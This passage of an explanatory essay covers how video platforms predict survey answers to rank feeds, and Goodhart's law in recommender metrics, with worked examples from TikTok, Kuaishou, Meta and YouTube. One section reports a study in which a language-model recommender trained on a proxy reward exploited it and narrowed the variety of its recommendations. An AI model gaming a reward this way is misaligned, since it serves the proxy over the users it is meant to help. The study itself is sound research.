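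In the workshop, most platforms reported that only a few percent of people used any ranking control other than following accounts. One platform had increased participation as much as tenfold by making controls easier to find or prompting people to use them. Even so, most users are likely to keep the weights the company chose.

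## Predicting survey answers so that satisfaction can enter the ranking

A value model can include satisfaction if the company can predict how each user would answer a question about each video. Platforms collect the answers they need for these predictions through item-level surveys, short questions asked in the feed about one recommended item. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using these surveys.

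The platform predicts survey answers in much the same way as it predicts likes. It surveys users about a small sample of views and trains a model on their answers, using what it knows about the user, the video and the user's likely behaviour. It then applies the model to every candidate video, including those it never asked about. Statisticians call filling in missing answers this way imputation.

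Suppose the invented video service asks people whether they are satisfied with a video. Under its first set of weights, it ranked the celebrity quarrels first and the bicycle lesson last. It now adds the predicted chance of a "satisfied" answer, with a weight of 30:

| Video | Score from behaviour | Predicted chance of "satisfied" | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle repair lesson | 6.2 | 85% | 31.7 |
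| Celebrity quarrels | 12.3 | 60% | 30.3 |
| Political shouting match | 9.6 | 40% | 21.6 |

Any weight above 24.4 puts the lesson first.

Predictions of survey answers are weak in practice, and one platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Such predictions are little help in guessing a single answer, but they can still help a ranker because it chooses among many candidates. If predictions and answers are normally distributed, the video with the highest prediction out of 100 will be, on average, about half a standard deviation more satisfying than a video picked at random.

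That calculation assumes that the model can rank one user's videos by how satisfying that user would find them. Some people say they are satisfied with nearly everything, so a model can predict their answers well without knowing which video they would prefer. TikTok's engineers report in *USM* that they had too few answers from any one user to check how well their survey model ordered that user's videos, so they checked it against likes, shares, dislikes and reports instead.

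### Who gets asked and who answers

A model trained on survey answers mostly learns the tastes of those who respond. To correct for this, TikTok weights each answer in training by the inverse of the predicted chance of a response, based on the same predictions it uses to adjust its A/B tests. An answer from someone with a 4% chance of responding counts 25 times, and one from someone with a 0.5% chance counts 200 times.

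The correction helped most in the quarter of cases with the lowest predicted chance of a response, where the model's chance of correctly telling an "I don't like it" answer from any other answer rose from 71% to 86%. But the test could only include people who responded, so it doesn't show how well the model works for those who never do. *USM* also notes that some users may answer at random.

The timing of the survey also affects which videos get rated. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks only after someone has watched a video for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so its answers leave out most of the videos that people swipe away immediately. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at Meta that appears at random, even after videos that people skipped.

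### How EASQ trains on so few answers

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (January 2026) describes EASQ, a method from Kuaishou's engineers. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of the questions. A million views therefore yield a million records of watch time but fewer than 100 answers. If a single model learned from both, the answers would have little effect. Giving each answer thousands of times more weight would make the ranker unstable, because one careless tap could noticeably change its behaviour.

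An earlier method, *SAQRec* (2024), predicted the missing survey answers. EASQ's engineers object that such methods train the satisfaction model separately, so the ranker can't continuously adapt to new answers. EASQ trains the two together but uses separate parameters for the survey answers.

The shared layers of the ranker turn the features *x* of a user and a video into a list of numbers, *h* = *W*₀*x*. A small add-on calculates a second list, *BAx*. This is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a way to adjust a large model by training relatively few extra parameters. If *W*₀ had 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it would contain a million parameters, while *A* and *B* could have 16,000 between them. The two lists then feed two branches:

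Input to the behaviour branch = *h* + fixed(*BAx*)

Input to the survey branch = fixed(*h*) + *BAx*

"Fixed" means the branch uses the numbers but can't change the parameters that produced them. The behaviour branch's training therefore changes *W*₀, and the survey branch's training changes *A* and *B*.

Both branches learn from pairs of videos. For each pair, the training process tries to reduce this loss, where σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1:

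Loss = −log σ(score of the preferred video − score of the other)

The loss is 0.69 if the two videos' scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred video scores 2 higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. The behaviour branch learns which video people responded to more, and the survey branch learns which one they said was more satisfying.

Up to this point, the answers reach the main ranking only through *BAx*. EASQ therefore adds a third loss, adapted from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models on people's choices between two responses:

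Preference loss = −log σ(0.1 × (log(*y*⁺/*y*⁻) − log(*s*⁺/*s*⁻)))

Here *y* is a score from the behaviour branch and *s* a score from the survey branch. The plus sign marks the video that users found more satisfying, and the minus sign marks the other. This loss can't change *s*, so training reduces it by raising *y*⁺ relative to *y*⁻. Suppose the survey branch gives the two videos 0.8 and 0.4, but the behaviour branch gives them 0.5 and 0.6, which is the wrong order. The loss is 0.738, and it would fall to 0.719 if the behaviour branch swapped its two scores.

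In ordinary DPO, *s* comes from a frozen copy of the model and keeps the new version from drifting too far. EASQ instead uses its survey branch, which keeps learning as answers arrive. But the factor of 0.1 makes the survey branch's scores matter little here, so most of the pressure to separate two videos comes from users' answers. If the survey branch scored the better video 100 times higher than the other while the behaviour branch scored them equally, that pressure would be only about 23% stronger than if both branches scored them equally.

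The total loss is a weighted sum:

Total loss = behaviour loss + *λ*₁ × survey loss + *λ*₂ × preference loss

In offline tests, increasing *λ*₂ improved the ranking up to a point and then made it worse. Removing the LoRA add-on hurt performance more than removing the preference loss did.

EASQ ranks live videos by the behaviour branch's score, which training has already adjusted towards the survey answers. TikTok instead adds predicted survey answers to its ranking formula as separate terms, so engineers can more easily change how much satisfaction counts by editing a weight. With EASQ, they would have to change *λ*₂ and let the ranker learn again.

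### A week on 5.1% of the traffic

Kuaishou tested EASQ for seven days on 5.1% of its main traffic, in two settings within its service. These are some of the changes relative to the existing ranker:

| Metric | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
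| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.042% | +0.043% |

The EASQ paper calls the gains statistically significant but gives no margins of error. The changes in satisfaction are large enough for a platform of Kuaishou's size to detect. If 70% of answers were "satisfied" before the test, the increases amount to about 0.65 and 0.37 percentage points. By the sample-size formula for satisfaction surveys, detecting them requires about 78,000 and 238,000 answers per group, which would take at least 0.8 and 2.4 billion views. Kuaishou has hundreds of millions of daily users, so 5% of its traffic could plausibly supply that many views in a week.

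The paper also reports that a combined questionnaire measure rose by 1.6% and 1.7%. These figures match the change in the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied answers, so they add no further evidence.

### Asking about interests

In January 2026 Meta described a similar system for Facebook Reels. It asks a random sample of viewers to answer, on a scale from 1 to 5, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Engineers convert the answers to yes or no, weight them to correct for sampling and non-response, and train a small model to predict these answers from the main ranker's existing predictions. The predicted interest then enters the final value formula, where it modestly raises some videos and lowers others. Meta also uses the predicted interest earlier, to find candidate videos.

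Meta reports that its survey model reached 63.2% precision, compared with 48.3% for an older rule of thumb for guessing interests. Precision here is the share of videos identified as interesting that users said matched their interests. Because the comparison is between two ways of identifying interests, it doesn't measure how much the whole feed improved.

Meta also gives each method's accuracy, which rose from 59.5% to 71.5%, and its recall, the share of true matches it found, which rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Together, the figures imply that about 39% of the videos matched. For every 1,000 answers, the results would be roughly:

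| Result | Older rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches correctly identified | 178 | 260 |
| Videos wrongly identified as matches | 191 | 151 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |

The older rule was a weak baseline, since labelling every video a poor match would have been correct 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rule. The survey model also had an advantage because it was trained on answers to the same question that determined the correct labels.

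In live tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, about ten times EASQ's gain in watch time, but Meta doesn't say which actions it counts as engagement. It also reports better retention without giving a figure.

### Asking about coming back

After users watched a video, Bakhshi and colleagues asked them to rate how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They asked other users how well a video matched their interests or whether it had been worth their time.

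They then tried to predict whether each person would come back the next day. A model that used the person's behaviour and background was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the person's answer to the question about returning raised this to 83.0%. Accuracy was 78.2% with the interest question and 78.0% with the "worth your time" question, and neither was a significant improvement. For people with little recorded history, the question about returning raised accuracy from 73% to 76%.

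The interest question barely helped here, although Meta reports that ranking Reels by predicted answers to it improved retention. Both findings can be true, because an answer may be a weak predictor of who will return and still help a ranker find videos that make people slightly more likely to return. An answer may also predict return without revealing much about the video. For example, someone who opens the app every morning may say they are likely to return whatever they have just watched.

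To use the question in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model on the clearly positive and clearly negative answers, leaving out the neutral ones. The ranker changes a video's score only when the prediction is fairly confident:

- Above a 76% predicted chance of a positive answer, the video gets a fixed bonus.
- Below 38%, it loses points in proportion to the shortfall.
- In between, its score stays the same.

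In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. Likes rose by 0.169%, and people chose "not interested" 2.6% less often. Bakhshi and colleagues caution that next-day returns and a two-week test don't establish longer-term value to users.

### When the behavioural signals conflict

A survey-trained ranker still learns mainly from behaviour, and different kinds of behaviour often favour different videos. A user might be more likely to finish one video but more likely to share another. *Uncertainty as Remedy*, a Kuaishou paper from July 2026, calls the gap between the order that behaviour suggests and the order that would satisfy the user "satisfaction label bias". If a user finds video A more satisfying than video B, the gap is 0.25 when six of eight predicted behaviours also favour A, and 0.75 when only two do.

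The method in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, called UAME, gives each video a mean score *μ* and a variance *σ*², which is larger when the behavioural signals conflict. The probability that A should rank above B is then:

P(A above B) = Φ((*μ*A − *μ*B)/√(*σ*²A + *σ*²B))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1.0 and 0.5, the probability is about 96% when both variances are 0.04, but only 64% when both are 1. During training, UAME gives the most weight to the pairs with the highest combined variance. Otherwise, the ranker would learn mostly from the easy pairs, on which all the behaviours agree. Live ranking uses only the means.

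To check whether the variance reflects satisfaction label bias, UAME's engineers treated questionnaire answers as an approximation of the truth. Variance and bias had a correlation of 0.65 across 3 million samples. Some correlation is expected, because when the behaviours split evenly on a pair, the gap between the label and the questionnaire answer is 0.5 whichever video the user prefers. In principle, the method would also miss a video that people watch, like and share but later regret, since those behaviours agree. Even so, the average variance was highest for the pairs with the largest gaps.

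Giving a conflicting pair more weight doesn't indicate which video is better. But adding UAME to EASQ, which also learns from survey answers, did improve the order. A video the user had called satisfying came first 53.1% of the time, up from 48.5%. In week-long live tests, adding UAME raised seven-day retention by 0.015% over EASQ and by 0.009% over EMER, Kuaishou's ranker trained only on behaviour. The paper reports no survey results from the live tests.

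For YouTube Shorts, *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a survey answer as one imperfect sign of a hidden value, alongside watch time, likes and dislikes. Most views have no survey answer, and the model leaves out these missing answers rather than counting them as negative. A separate part of the model estimates what would be normal given the video's length, the user's habits and the session, so that the rest of the model can capture what those factors don't explain.

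The hidden value has three parts: how much the user is likely to watch, how likely they are to respond actively, and whether the response is likely to be positive or negative. Survey answers and negative feedback help establish which direction counts as positive. The final score leaves out the likelihood of responding, because angry comments also count as responses. In a 14-day test, the method raised YouTube's main "viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67%, but Chang and colleagues don't define that metric.

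### Whether the answers add anything to behaviour

EASQ validated its survey question by comparing the answers with behaviour. Users who said they were satisfied had responded to the video more than they usually did, and those who said they were dissatisfied had responded less. Jacobs and Wallach would call this convergent validity, and it suggests that users understood the question and weren't all answering at random.

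But Kuaishou introduced the survey because behaviour can be misleading. The user who watches eleven minutes of celebrity quarrels and regrets it should give an answer that contradicts the viewing record. Agreement with behaviour can't show that the survey captures cases like this. If the answers always matched behaviour, the survey would be useless, because the platform could get the same information from behaviour.

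Two other results suggest that survey answers contain information that engagement signals lack. Bakhshi and colleagues found little overlap between answers about returning and any of the usual engagement signals. Random answers would also show little overlap, but these answers improved predictions of who came back.

In the tests of UAME, EASQ matched seven of eight predicted behaviours less closely than EMER did. For watch time, agreement was 0.598 for EASQ and 0.667 for EMER. The survey answers may have moved the ranking away from behaviour, as intended, but EASQ's extra components may also have made it worse at learning from behaviour.

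A company could test this more directly by looking only at cases where survey answers and viewing records conflict, such as videos that people watched to the end but called unsatisfying. It could check which better predicts what the same people say about the whole session the next day.

### Training and grading with the same survey

EASQ is trained on "satisfied" survey answers and tested by counting them. The test answers are new, so the gain shows that the ranker learned something that applies beyond its training data, but this may be a quirk in how people respond to the question.

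Suppose that viewers value ordinary videos and cute animal videos equally, but 80% say they are satisfied with an ordinary video and 90% with an animal video, because a negative answer about a cute animal feels unkind. If a new ranker increases the share of animal videos from 10% to 20%, satisfied answers rise from 81% to 82%, although viewers are no better off. That relative gain of 1.2% is larger than EASQ's in either setting.

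The rule for showing the question can mislead in a similar way. If a new ranking recommends more videos that annoy people within a few seconds, they will swipe away before the question appears, so the survey won't record their dissatisfaction.

The same objection applies to Meta's increase in high ratings and to TikTok's survey model, which reduced the share of survey responses in which users called a video inappropriate by 3.53% in one test. Weighting the answers for non-response doesn't solve the problem, because people who answer and people who don't could have the same bias toward kittens.

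### Retention as a partly independent check

People also came back more often, which suggests that the extra "satisfied" answers didn't come only from a quirk of the question. None of EASQ's three losses includes retention, so training on the survey doesn't automatically raise it.

In early 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using item-level surveys in ranking improves retention. There is now some evidence, including the results from EASQ and from Bakhshi and colleagues. *USM* also reports that a more accurate version of TikTok's survey model raised long-term retention by 0.01%.

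These gains are very small. If Kuaishou's measure counts the days on which people use the app, and the average is five days a week, an increase of 0.042% means one extra day of use a week for about every 480 users. The effect could grow after the first week, or fade as the novelty wears off.

Retention is also only a partly independent check on what these systems learn. EASQ increased watch time as well as satisfaction, so people may have returned because the feed had become more absorbing. Retention is an even weaker check when the survey asks people whether they will come back, because the ranker is trained on those answers.

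The choice of question can reduce the independence further. Several platforms at the workshop had a survey model that correlated with long-term retention, but they had also tried surveys that did not. Whether a survey correlated depended on its wording and on how the platform defined retention. A company that tries several questions and keeps the one that goes with higher retention has used retention to choose its survey, so a later rise in retention is weaker evidence that the survey measures satisfaction.

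Outcomes outside the survey can provide further checks. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The survey didn't ask about misinformation, so the drop is harder to attribute to a quirk in the answers.

The invented video service could use its monthly satisfaction question in the same way, as long as it didn't train the ranker on those answers. It would instead train the ranker on answers about single videos and keep a holdout group for several months. If the only change was that people saw more kitten videos and rated them "satisfied" out of politeness, the monthly results should be about the same in both groups.

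## Why a good measure can become a bad target

The polite answers about kitten videos would do little harm if the company only read them, but a ranker trained on them learns to favour whatever gets polite answers. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

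*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail as a target: selecting for error, going beyond the observed range, mistaking correlation for cause, and gaming. They often occur together, but they do different amounts of damage and call for different defences.

### Selecting for error

Suppose an item's proxy score is its value to the user plus an error, where value and error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Value accounts for half the variance in the scores, so an item with a score of 4 has an expected value of 2. If a ranker picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 items, that item will have an average score of 4.58 and an average value of 2.29. If the ranker could select on value directly, the average value would be 3.24.

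With only two items to choose from, the ranker achieves a gain of 0.40 out of a possible 0.56. In both cases it gets 71% of the possible gain, because the correlation between score and value is 0.71. But the shortfall grows from 0.17 to 0.95 as the number of candidates rises.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and point out that no inexact measure can avoid it. It is the mildest of the four, since the item with the highest score is still the best choice available. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests the remedy "just use Bayes", which in this example means dividing each score by 1 plus the variance of its error. A new video with a score of 3 and an error variance of 2 then has an expected value of 1, while an established video with a score of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 1.6 and should rank first.

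Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the calculation to errors that depend on value. If value has variance *a*, the error has variance *b* and their covariance is *c*, then at high scores each extra point adds this much expected value:

(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

The numerator is the covariance between score and value. So if everything is normally distributed and the proxy correlates positively with value overall, choosing a higher score always raises value on average. But the correlation weakens among the top-scoring items, falling in the example from 0.71 overall to about 0.30 among the top 1%. A team that checks its proxy only on the items the ranker chose may therefore think the proxy is much worse than it is.

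### Rare but enormous errors

The result changes if a few errors are enormous. Suppose one item in 1,000 has an extra error of at least 20 points and often thousands, perhaps because people leave it playing in empty rooms. Such an item ranks first whenever it is among the candidates, but its expected value is zero, the same as for an item picked at random.

| Items to choose from | Value if visible | Value with normal errors | Value with rare enormous errors |
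|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

A team that tested this proxy on ten items at a time would hardly notice the problem, but with 10,000 candidates the ranker's picks would be about as good as random ones.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability falls only slowly as its size grows. If such an error is independent of value, and value has a sufficiently thinner tail, the expected value of items scoring above a threshold approaches the overall average as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high score almost always results from a huge error. With thin-tailed errors, such as normal ones, a huge error is so unlikely that a very high score usually requires high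 value too. Expected value then keeps rising with the threshold, provided that value has no upper limit.

Selecting items by a proxy can do worse than selecting at random if the proxy's errors depend on the items' true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that if the worst items have the heaviest-tailed errors, choosing ever higher scores can lead to ever worse items. They also show by simulation that a high correlation between proxy and true scores doesn't ensure that the top choice is good. In the simulation, a recommender's user gradually comes to prefer whatever they have already seen, and the test for choosing an algorithm underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, test scores correlated at 0.8 with true scores, but the algorithm with the best test score had a true score of 986, while the best available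 was 56,539. The scoring rule exaggerates this gap, because a single recommendation that exactly matched the user's current taste would earn 100,000 points.

Whether real errors have heavy tails is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two models that rate language models' answers were broadly consistent with thin tails. In a feed, the predicted chance of a like can't exceed 100%, which limits how far one bad prediction can raise an item, but predicted watch time has no such limit unless the company sets one.

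### Going beyond the observed range

A proxy may also track value only within a certain range. Suppose a session of *t* minutes is worth *t* − *t*²/120 to the user, and the video service has data only on sessions of 10 to 30 minutes. Value rises from 9.2 to 22.5 over that range, and a straight line fits it well enough. The line predicts a value of 82.5 for a two-hour session, but the true value peaks at one hour and falls to zero at two.

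This is extremal Goodhart, which is harder to anticipate than selection on error because data from ordinary sessions may not show where the relationship will change. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the model is too simple, as here, from cases where the world itself works differently beyond some point.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports failures of this kind in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in training a language model. In the traffic simulation, the goal was to shorten commuting times and the proxy was average speed. Under normal driving, higher average speed was correlated with shorter commutes. The correlation broke down when a program was trained to maximise average speed, and commutes became longer than under normal driving.

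### A bigger "like" button

At Spotify, a like usually means that someone wants to hear a song again, so it is a plausible early sign of retention. Schultzberg considers a team that tries to increase likes by making the button bigger or animating it. People will probably press it more often, but they won't have discovered any more music they love.

Suppose 40% of users like many songs, and 90% of them stay, compared with 70% of other users. Overall retention is 78%. A bigger like button then turns another 20% of all users into frequent likers without affecting whether they stay. An analyst using the old rates would predict 82% retention, but it remains at 78%. Retention among frequent likers falls from 90% to 83%, so liking many songs is now weaker evidence that a user will stay.

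Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart. Likes and retention rise together when people find good music, but raising likes in some other way doesn't improve retention. Schultzberg thinks retention could even fall as likes rise, which is called the surrogate paradox, if people come back to a library full of songs they don't much like.

The bigger button is an illustration. Schultzberg also recalls real experiments in which a team raised a proxy by 20% and the north-star metric later turned out to have barely moved, but gives no data. In Schultzberg's account, such mistakes persist because companies often judge teams by quarterly metrics, and by the time the retention figures arrive, the team may be working on something else. Models of customers' lifetime value can also hide the problem. If likes have a large weight in the model, a bigger button raises predicted lifetime value, which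 the team may mistake for further evidence that the change worked.

### Gaming

In the cases so far, nobody was trying to mislead the company. But creators gain from high scores, and some will find ways to get them without making better videos. Suppose the creators of ten of the 1,000 items in the first calculation can each add 3 points to their score. The highest-scoring of these ten will average 5.18 and will usually beat the best of the rest, which averages 4.58. Its expected value is only 1.09 instead of 2.29, so manipulation by 1% of creators roughly halves the value of the usual winner.

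Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "adversarial Goodhart" for cases where people exploit a measure for their own ends. One form is the cobra effect, named after a supposed episode in colonial India, where officials paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Publishers likewise adapted to the incentives when Facebook changed its ranking in 2018.

A platform may not recognize gaming of its metric as a loss. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models users who coordinate their ratings to promote certain content. If the platform's objective is the total of reported ratings, an effective campaign raises that total above what honest ratings would produce.

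### What an incomplete objective leaves out

A perfectly measured proxy can still fail because it omits something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use a recommender as their example. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Since diversity and well-being are hard to measure, the ranker maximises only revenue plus quality. With an illustrative starting point, this happens:

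| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The ranker helps at first because revenue and quality start out low. After that, each further gain in the proxy does more harm than good. If diversity and well-being can't fall below zero, the loss stops growing at 14.1.

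The paper's main theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. It assumes that:

- utility is continuous and increases with every attribute;
- every attribute uses up a limited resource;
- moving too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable (formally, the possible states with at least a given utility form a compact set);
- the proxy is fixed, increases with each attribute it includes, and omits at least one;
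- the system eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

Under these conditions, if an attribute that the proxy omits can fall far enough, a system that maximizes the proxy will end up at or below any given level of utility, however low. Even from the state with the highest proxy value above that level, the system can raise the proxy further by reducing the omitted attribute a little and spending the freed resources on an included one. The proxy's maximum must therefore be in a state with utility at or below that level.

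How far this applies to a feed depends mostly on the last assumption and on how low the omitted attributes can go. Users can close the app, which limits how much a feed can harm them, but this doesn't protect people who are harmed by what others see.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that designers keep correcting the proxy. At each step, the designers include the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. In the example, those are revenue and quality until all four amounts reach 5, when the designers should stop. Each step is certain to raise utility if the system wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for the designers to keep up. If the system might waste resources, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately. The designers must also know which attributes matter most at each step, so they need some idea of the current levels of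 diversity and well-being, which they left out because they were hard to measure.

Training on a proxy can reduce variety with little change in accuracy. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, trained a language model to recommend beauty products, using a conventional recommender's scores as the reward. Across 15,750 test users, the number of different products ranked first fell from 1,317 to 837. Accuracy, the share of users whose next product appeared in their top ten, barely changed, from 8.51% to 8.43%, so a team tracking only accuracy would have missed the loss. Ranking directly by the conventional recommender's scores put 3,407 different products first, so the scores themselves did not lack variety. However, some products had high average scores across all users, and training exaggerated their advantage. When the researchers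 subtracted each product's average from its scores, the number of different products ranked first rose to 1,830, with accuracy at 8.13%.

### Engagement and the value of niche items

Engagement also doesn't measure how much people value what they choose. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows a user two items per visit. The user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 on average to everyone. Niche items are worth −1 to most people, but a small share *p* of users values them at (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 99 if *p* is 1%.

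If *p* is small enough, the platform maximises engagement by always showing two popular items. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts with one item of each kind and drops the niche items once the user's choices suggest that they aren't an enthusiast. For most users, that takes a single visit. The results depend on how much the platform values the next visit relative to the current one:

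| Relative value of the next visit | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 90% | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 99% | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 99.9% | −0.011% | +53.7% |

An enthusiast who sees only popular items still picks one on 84% of visits. Showing niche items can raise that rate to at most 100%, but it raises the value of a visit from about 2 to 99. Engagement counts each choice once, whether the user finds the item mildly pleasant or wonderful.

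The size of the gain depends on the model's assumption that as enthusiasts become rarer, each values niche items more, so their total contribution stays the same. If 1% of users valued niche items at 10 instead of 99, the gain in utility would be only about 4%. The model also uses no platform data. Its more robust lesson is that a short trial of unusual items can reduce engagement very little, so a small loss in an A/B test is a poor reason to rule out such a trial.

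### What the defences miss

When several proxies are averaged, selection depends less on the errors in any one of them. In the first calculation, averaging four proxies with independent errors raises the expected value of the highest-scoring of 1,000 items from 2.29 to 2.90. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the figure is 2.54, and adding more proxies can't raise it above 2.65. Predictions trained on the same viewing records probably share many errors. Schultzberg also recommends several proxies, because a team can't easily inflate one without harming others if they are different enough. But using several proxies doesn't help with anything that all of them omit. A team can add guardrails for the omissions, but as Laidlaw and colleagues observe of constraints in general, this shifts the difficulty from specifying the objective to specifying the constraints.

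A company can also limit how hard it optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals for doing this, including choosing at random from the top few percent of items instead of always taking the one with the highest score. If the scores have rare but enormous errors, a random pick from the top 50 of 1,000 items has an expected value of about 1.4, compared with 0.84 for the top item. If the errors are normally distributed, picking at random reduces the expected value from 2.29 to about 1.5. So the company needs to know something about its errors to tell whether limiting optimisation would help.

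Another kind of cap penalises a system for departing from its existing behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that with a suitable penalty, maximising the proxy guarantees a minimum improvement in the true goal. The more closely the proxy and the true goal correlate under existing behaviour, the weaker the penalty can be. However, Kwa and colleagues show that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty usually applied to language models can fail, because a system can get a very high average score from very rare outputs while hardly changing its overall behaviour. And if a company treats each new version as the baseline for the next, many small changes can still add up to a large departure from the original behaviour.

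Zito and colleagues revise their proxy metric by refitting its weights, which deals with relationships that change over time. But revision can only respond to damage that someone has measured, and it comes too late to prevent harm done in the meantime. Creators will also study the new metric as they did the old one.

### When a proxy survives optimisation

Schultzberg accepts that a team could safely optimise a valid surrogate directly if its relationship with retention held at every level the team's changes might reach. It might not hold if, for example, liking more songs improved retention only up to a few hundred likes. Both surrogacy and this condition are hard to verify.

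A proxy is more likely to remain useful as a target if it is close to the goal. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) compared ways of rewarding a recommender during training. Rewards based on similarity of meaning or on another recommender's scores diverged from ranking quality as training went on, while a reward for predicting the actual next item and ranking wrong answers lower stayed in line with it. A company can use such a reward only when it can check the goal directly, such as when predicting the next purchase.

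Whether a rise in a proxy reflects a real improvement depends largely on how the team produced it. Schultzberg advises designing changes for the long-term outcome and using the proxy only to check whether they worked. If a video service repairs videos that stall, watch time should rise because watching has become more pleasant, and the increase is good evidence that the repair helped. The team would learn little about whether users are better off if it gained the same number of minutes by turning autoplay back on.

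## How YouTube and Facebook replaced their proxies

During the 2010s, YouTube and Facebook each decided they were optimising the wrong metric. YouTube moved from views to watch time and then added satisfaction surveys, while Facebook told its teams to pursue "meaningful social interactions". Most public information about these changes comes from executives' recollections, papers by the companies' engineers, and internal Facebook documents that became public in 2021. The companies have explained their intentions much more fully than their formulas or results.

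### From views to watch time

In 2011 a YouTube team was building a new system to suggest which video to watch next. Cristos Goodrow, later YouTube's vice president of engineering, expected the system to increase views but doubted that views were the right goal. That September he emailed YouTube's leaders to propose watch time instead, according to the blog post *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*.

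Stray quotes Goodrow's reasoning from *Measure What Matters*, a 2017 book by the investor John Doerr. Goodrow said that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. With this assumption, YouTube's metric first diverged from the company's stated aim of making viewers happy, because someone who wants to know how to reset a boiler is better off with the one-minute video. A company that defines happiness as minutes watched can't use its viewing data to find cases where a shorter video serves the viewer better.

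Watch time corrected a fault in view counts. Goodrow later gave the example, on YouTube's blog, of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match who keeps clicking on videos of fans talking about it in their bedrooms. Each click counts as a view, although the person leaves within seconds. When YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%, but the company kept the change.

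YouTube told creators that more viewing was a sign of happier viewers and would earn creators more revenue. The new system favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever the viewer watched next. YouTube therefore advised creators not to shorten videos just to raise completion rates, and warned that padding them could also backfire.

Edwin Chen, who used to work at YouTube, remembers the results differently. In *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?*, he writes that optimising for watch time led to "longer videos for the sake of longer videos" and to clicks on racy thumbnails. YouTube had mentioned such thumbnails as a reason for abandoning views. Chen gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how common either problem was.

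### A billion hours a day

In 2012 YouTube set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day. When it explained the new metric to creators, people were watching about 4 billion hours a month, or roughly 130 million a day, so viewing had to grow more than sevenfold. MediaPost's *How YouTube's Big Goal Backfired* reports that the company was a third of the way there by 2014, when Susan Wojcicki became chief executive. Wojcicki thought such a clear, measurable goal would energise people.

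The watch-time target also determined what YouTube's engineers worked on. They looked for changes that would increase watch time by as little as 0.2%, and in 2016 they found about 150. If each had added exactly 0.2% and the gains had compounded, watch time would have risen by 35% (1.002¹⁵⁰ ≈ 1.35). According to Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, YouTube reached its target that October, two months early.

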